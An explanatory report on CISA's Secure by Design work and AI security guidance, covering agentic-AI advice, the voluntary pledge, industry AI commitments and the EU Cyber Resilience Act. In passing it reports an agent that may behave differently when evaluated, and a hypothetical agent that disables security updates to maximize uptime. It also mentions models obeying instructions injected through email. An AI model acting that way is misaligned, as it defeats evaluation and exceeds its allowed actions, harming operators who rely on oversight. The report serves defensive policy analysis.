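In December 2025 CISA and its partners published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water plants. They wrote mainly for the owners and operators of that equipment, advising them to consider whether AI suits the task, to keep human oversight, and to make sure the system can fail safely.

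Under CISA's 2026 guidance on open-source software, federal agencies should judge whether a project is trustworthy before using its code and keep track of the open-source software they have, CyberScoop reported. The guidance also covers AI models with downloadable weights, which agencies should approach differently from other open-source software. Agencies that write software should also check a project for passwords and encryption keys before publishing it, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026).

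### Agents that may behave unexpectedly

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced guidance on agentic AI, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions through other software with limited supervision. CISA wrote it with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, and to put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency gains.

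The agencies' reason is that nobody can yet test an agent well enough to rule out unexpected behavior. Small changes in wording can affect test results, and an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated. In the agencies' hypothetical example, an agent assigned to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agent would be following its instructions literally, without any interference from an attacker.

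Reversibility limits the damage from such a surprise. Suppose a company uses an agent to clear out unused staff accounts. Letting the agent delete them is quickest, but in a reversible design it only suspends them, and a person approves the deletions a month later. If the agent has misjudged which accounts are unused, the company can restore them in minutes. The reversible design is slower and takes some of the staff time the company hoped to save by using an agent.

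Some of an agent's actions, such as emailing a secret to a stranger, can't be undone. Where a mistake would do serious harm, the agencies want a person to approve each action beforehand, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Approval is therefore practical only if the agent seldom needs it, which is one reason to follow the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies also report that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations have already gone beyond that advice.

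The agencies still hold to the 2023 argument. They call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to manage them with established principles, including Secure by Design. But they also conclude that agents bring risks beyond those of traditional software. The two positions are compatible, because planning for failure is an old security practice. In 2024 the NSA and its partners were already telling operators to assume that an intruder had got in, and operators of agents also have to plan for harm that occurs without one.

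In October 2026 guidance on environments for testing frontier models (the most capable AI models), the agencies said recent incidents confirm traditional security principles but also raise new considerations.

### Whether the burden has moved

In the agentic guidance, the agencies label each set of practices with its main audience. The design practices are mostly for developers, the development practices for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation practices for vendors and operators. The other documents each focus more clearly on one audience.

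| Guidance | Date | Who has most of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | November 2023 | Makers |
| Roadmap for AI | November 2023 | CISA itself |
| Deploying AI systems | April 2024 | Operators |
| Post on open-source AI | 2024 | Makers |
| Post on red teaming | November 2024 | Makers |
| AI data security | May 2025 | Operators |
| AI in operational technology | December 2025 | Operators |
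| Agentic AI | May 2026 | Makers and operators |
| SBOM elements for AI | May 2026 | Makers |
| Open-source software in federal agencies | Summer 2026 | Operators |

Of the ten documents, four are mainly for makers and four are mainly for operators. Of the five published since the start of 2025, three are mainly for operators and only one is mainly for makers. If the number of documents measured the security burden, that burden would be shifting slightly towards customers, whereas CISA wants it to shift towards makers.

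A more innocent explanation is that the 2023 Guidelines already told makers what to do, and the NSA and its partners wrote the deployment guidance to expand on the last two of the four stages. Operators also need advice while the products they buy remain imperfect. The tally counts who receives advice, so it can't show whether makers follow it or whether operators now have less work.

The meaning of Secure by Design varies across these documents. In the 2023 Guidelines, the Roadmap and the two staff posts, it refers to makers' responsibilities to others. The deployment guidance uses it for both a quality to look for in a product and a task that operators should do themselves. In the agentic guidance, "secure by default" includes configuring an agent to stop and request human input when it is uncertain. Vendors and operators share that work, whereas under CISA's original definition, customers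 would receive a product that needed little or no configuration.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of influence than a citation. For example, the NSA and its partners recommend data security measures "from inception", but engineers gave such advice long before CISA began its campaign.

### CISA's place in federal AI policy

The Trump administration also used the phrase in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, which called for secure-by-design AI in safety-critical and homeland security uses. A separate passage on promoting secure-by-design AI assigned the work to the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department's standards institute and its centre for AI testing had supporting roles. The Defense Department was to keep refining its own AI frameworks and the intelligence office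 was to publish a standard for AI assurance, but the passage gave CISA no task.

It also resembles CISA's principle more than it adopts it. It mainly aims to protect the AI systems that the government relies on from malicious inputs, and does not cover makers taking responsibility for their customers' security. The plan assigned other work to the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, including setting up a new centre for sharing information about threats to AI.

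On its page of AI publications, CISA describes its role as advancing the administration's goal of safe, secure and resilient AI, "starting with being secure by design". But its formal position has weakened. In November 2024, CISA was a founding member of a government task force for testing advanced AI models, as Spring and Bawa noted. In autumn 2026, the White House left CISA out of the administration's own AI task force, as Geller reported. CISA can still publish advice, but it has fewer chances to turn that advice into federal policy.

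## What companies have promised and what can be checked

Software makers are free to ignore CISA's Secure by Design guidance. In May 2024, the agency asked them for public commitments and announced that 68 companies, including several AI developers, had signed its Secure by Design Pledge. The pledge covers software in general, and AI developers have also made promises specifically about AI.

### How the pledge works

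The pledge covers enterprise software, whether customers install it or use it online. It does not cover consumer products or physical devices, though companies may choose to report on them. A chatbot sold to businesses would therefore be covered, but its consumer version would not.

A company that signs CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* agrees to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals over the following year. If it makes measurable progress on a goal, it should publish how it did so. If it makes none, CISA encourages it to tell the agency what it tried and what prevented progress.

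Signers choose how to show their progress. For multi-factor authentication, for example, a company could publish the share of its customers who use it, or write a blog post announcing that it is now on by default. It may also begin with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. This flexibility suits companies with very different products, but it makes signers hard to compare and lets each one report whatever looks best.

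The pledge is not legally binding. CISA neither enforces it nor verifies that signers keep it.

### The seven goals applied to a language model

Suppose a company runs a language model on its own servers and sells access to other businesses, whose programs send the model text and receive answers. The table lists the seven goals and what this company could do about each.

| Goal | What signers promise to work towards | What the model company could do |
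|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Getting more customers to use it | Require it for anyone who manages a customer's account |
| Default passwords | Reducing them | Give every customer separate credentials |
| Classes of vulnerability | Significantly reducing at least one class | Use parameterised queries throughout its website |
| Security patches | Getting customers to install more of them | Patch its own servers, so that customers have less to install |
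| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Publishing a policy that lets the public test products and report flaws without fear of a lawsuit | Accept reports about both its website and its model |
| CVE records | Naming the product and type of flaw in every record, and promptly publishing records for certain serious flaws | Publish records for flaws in any software it gives customers to install |
| Evidence of intrusions | Helping customers gather more of it | Provide free logs of who signed in and who changed settings |

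These steps would protect the company's customers. If a thief stole a customer's password, multi-factor authentication might keep the thief out. If the thief got in anyway, the logs would help the customer find out what had happened. A disclosure policy would also be an improvement for the many AI developers that have no channel for reporting flaws.

But none of the seven goals sets a target for the model's behaviour. The company could meet them all with a model that follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email or repeats private passages from its training data.

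The pledge's goal of reducing classes of vulnerability comes closest to covering prompt injection, because signers choose the class and prompt injection has its own CWE entry. However, CISA's examples are flaws that developers already know how to prevent, such as SQL injection and memory errors. Prompt injection has no known complete remedy, and a company could choose an easier class that would count equally toward the goal.

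The goal on CVE records also leaves a gap for hosted models. A signer must publish a record for a serious flaw only if customers have to act to patch it or there is evidence that attackers are using it. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of 2025 seems to have met neither condition, since Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and CISA's assessment listed no exploitation. That flaw has a CVE record anyway, and CISA encourages signers to go beyond the minimum. But a signer could fix a similar flaw without publishing a record and still keep its promise.

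Outsiders can check some of the goals without CISA's help. Anyone can read a disclosure policy or look up a company's CVE records to see whether they are complete. A customer can see whether a new account requires a second proof of identity and whether logs cost extra. But usually only the maker knows how many customers have installed a patch. Removing whole classes of flaw is central to Secure by Design, but this goal is among the hardest to check. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a class of flaw is becoming rarer, since a rise in CVE records may only reflect a more thorough search.

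### Who has signed

The list of signers grew quickly at first. More than 200 companies besides Google had joined by 22 October 2024, when Google published *7 ways we’re incorporating security by design into our products and services*, a summary of its white paper on the pledge (date from SiliconANGLE's *Google highlights seven key security goals*, 2024). Cybersecurity Dive put the total at more than 250 in April 2025, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) put it at 367 by July 2026. Roughly 180 companies therefore joined in the first eleven months and fewer than 120 in the next fifteen.

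Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Scale AI were among the original 68 signers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not. An undated later edition of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, which gives a total of 267 companies, doesn't include them or Meta. Any of the three may have joined since, as about 100 more companies had signed by July 2026.

Whether a company has signed the pledge is weak evidence of how good its security is. A company can follow every practice in the pledge without signing it, and many of the signers sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to appear on a government list of companies that care about security.

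### What signers have reported

CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to accounts from ten companies, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. It omits Google's white paper, so more than ten companies have reported. The accounts differ in breadth. Judging by their titles, Amazon's three entries are all about multi-factor authentication, while Cloudflare's four also cover audit logs and reducing classes of vulnerabilities.

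Microsoft published some of the most detailed figures in an April 2025 report on its company-wide security programme. The company had removed more than 6.3 million old or unused "tenants", organisations' separate spaces in its cloud, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). It had also deployed 98,000 specially protected devices for accessing sensitive systems. Both steps are sensible, since an intruder can hide in a forgotten tenant or enter through an employee's laptop. Microsoft also reported devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work for 11 months, according to Bright Defense.

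These figures measure Microsoft's efforts, not its customers' safety. By November 2025, Microsoft had made multi-factor authentication mandatory for all users of Azure, its cloud service. This change is more useful to customers, who can confirm it when they sign in. It is also a large increase from the figure Easterly cited in 2023, about a quarter of enterprise customers, though the two groups are not the same.

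These figures could show that Azure accounts are harder to steal, but none of them measures how Microsoft's AI models behave, including whether Copilot is more resistant to deceptive inputs.

### Promises about AI in particular

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to guard unreleased model weights against theft, make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws, and test their models before release, partly with outside experts. The commitments don't cite Secure by Design, and they came four weeks before Lai and Spring published their essay, so the essay cannot have prompted them.

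The companies' AI commitments cover the model itself, which the Secure by Design pledge leaves out. But the companies agreed to run tests without agreeing on what result would be good enough, and they accepted no outside check on whether they kept the commitments.

In July 2024 a group of companies including Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI founded the Coalition for Secure AI under OASIS Open, an organisation that develops technical standards. The coalition's purpose is to give developers guidance and tools for building AI systems that are Secure by Design, and the founders used that CISA phrase in their announcement. Its work covers risks such as prompt injection, poisoned data and model theft. Members work on shared methods, and joining does not commit a company to any target for its own products.

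OpenAI and Anthropic took part in both efforts, so their absence from the pledge's early lists does not reflect a general reluctance to make voluntary commitments.

The Department of Homeland Security made the most direct request for Secure by Design AI in its November 2024 framework for using AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. It asked AI developers to adopt Secure by Design, test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*. The framework also covered cloud companies, infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

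The department wrote the framework with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory group set up on President Biden's order. The board included leading AI companies, and Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that all 23 members supported the framework. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the department's secretary, expected the members to follow it and persuade others to do so. But the framework was voluntary, and President Trump revoked Biden's order two months after its release.

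The independent assessments are the most useful idea here for checking promises, because someone other than the developer would examine the model. But developers only had to "support" the assessments, and could do so without publishing a result.

### The programme after its leaders left

By then the Secure by Design programme was about to lose the people who ran it. Jack Cable left CISA in January 2025. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures on 21 April, according to MeriTalk, and took the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer. Some people who followed the programme expected it to fade. One told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might renew the pledge but limit its resources, "essentially shuttering it".

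In CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign*, Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, said the agency still urged companies to build products that are secure by design. She said its approaches would evolve but its commitment to the principles remained "steadfast".

CISA has kept to that in its publications. It still described Secure by Design as one of its initiatives in *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and in a review of vulnerabilities published in August 2026 it again urged makers to eliminate whole classes of flaw. The growing list of signers suggests that the pledge has survived too. It is less clear how much CISA does to hold signers to it, now that the officials who recruited them have left and the agency has lost many of its staff.

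Lord and Zabierek moved to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and then launched the Software Safety Institute on 9 November 2026. They plan to measure the state of software security, which would provide some of the outside checking the pledge lacks. They also want software makers to be accountable for the quality of public records about vulnerabilities in their products.

In their launch argument, Zabierek and Lord discuss AI mainly as a tool for finding flaws. They object that much of the advice about such tools is for operators to install updates faster, when makers could have prevented the flaws. Using AI to find flaws is different from securing AI systems. If an AI tool finds a memory error in a twenty-year-old office program, the flaw is in that program. Cleaning up old software will make the servers that run AI safer, but it won't stop prompt injection.

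### Whether voluntary promises are enough

Voluntary promises are quick to obtain. CISA recruited more than 250 companies in under a year, without waiting for Congress. Voluntary guidance is also easy to revise. Mayorkas made this argument for the Homeland Security framework, saying that detailed prescriptions would not keep up with AI. This is a good reason not to write today's technical methods into law, though it applies less to a basic duty such as reporting an attack.

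Some signers have also made specific changes. Snowflake, which stores data for other companies, announced that it would block sign-ins that use only a password by November 2025. This is a good promise because it has a date and customers can see whether Snowflake kept it. Halfway through the pledge's first year, Cable said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that the pledge had "exceeded expectations", but he was not a neutral judge because he helped to lead the programme.

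It is hard to know how much of this the pledge caused. Google traces its work on multi-factor authentication to 2010, fourteen years before it signed. Companies that were already improving risked the least by signing and would probably have kept improving anyway.

Critics can also point to how the pledge came about. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA originally wanted firmer commitments but softened them after industry executives pushed back. A company that helped weaken the pledge would give up little by signing it. Mayorkas said that wide adoption of the Homeland Security framework could "ward off precipitous regulation", which gives AI developers a reason to take part but also gives people who think regulation is needed a reason to be suspicious.

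CISA's August 2026 review found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities involved types of flaw that had ranked among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) concludes that voluntary pledges have "underdelivered". The figure alone can't establish that, because the catalogue includes products from companies that never signed the pledge and flaws that long predate it. A fairer test would compare signers with similar companies that did not sign.

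Buyers can make a voluntary promise binding by writing it into a contract, as CISA encourages. A large bank could require an AI company to provide free logs and to report serious flaws within a set time. Small customers, whose security burden CISA most wants to reduce, can rarely demand such terms.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Signers of CISA's pledge, by comparison,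 promise only to publish CVE records in a "timely manner".

A deadline in hours is much easier to check than a good-faith effort. But the September duties cover reporting, and a maker can report every attack on time while selling a badly designed product. The Act also applies to products, so it may not cover a company that only sells access to a model over the internet, like the one in the example above.
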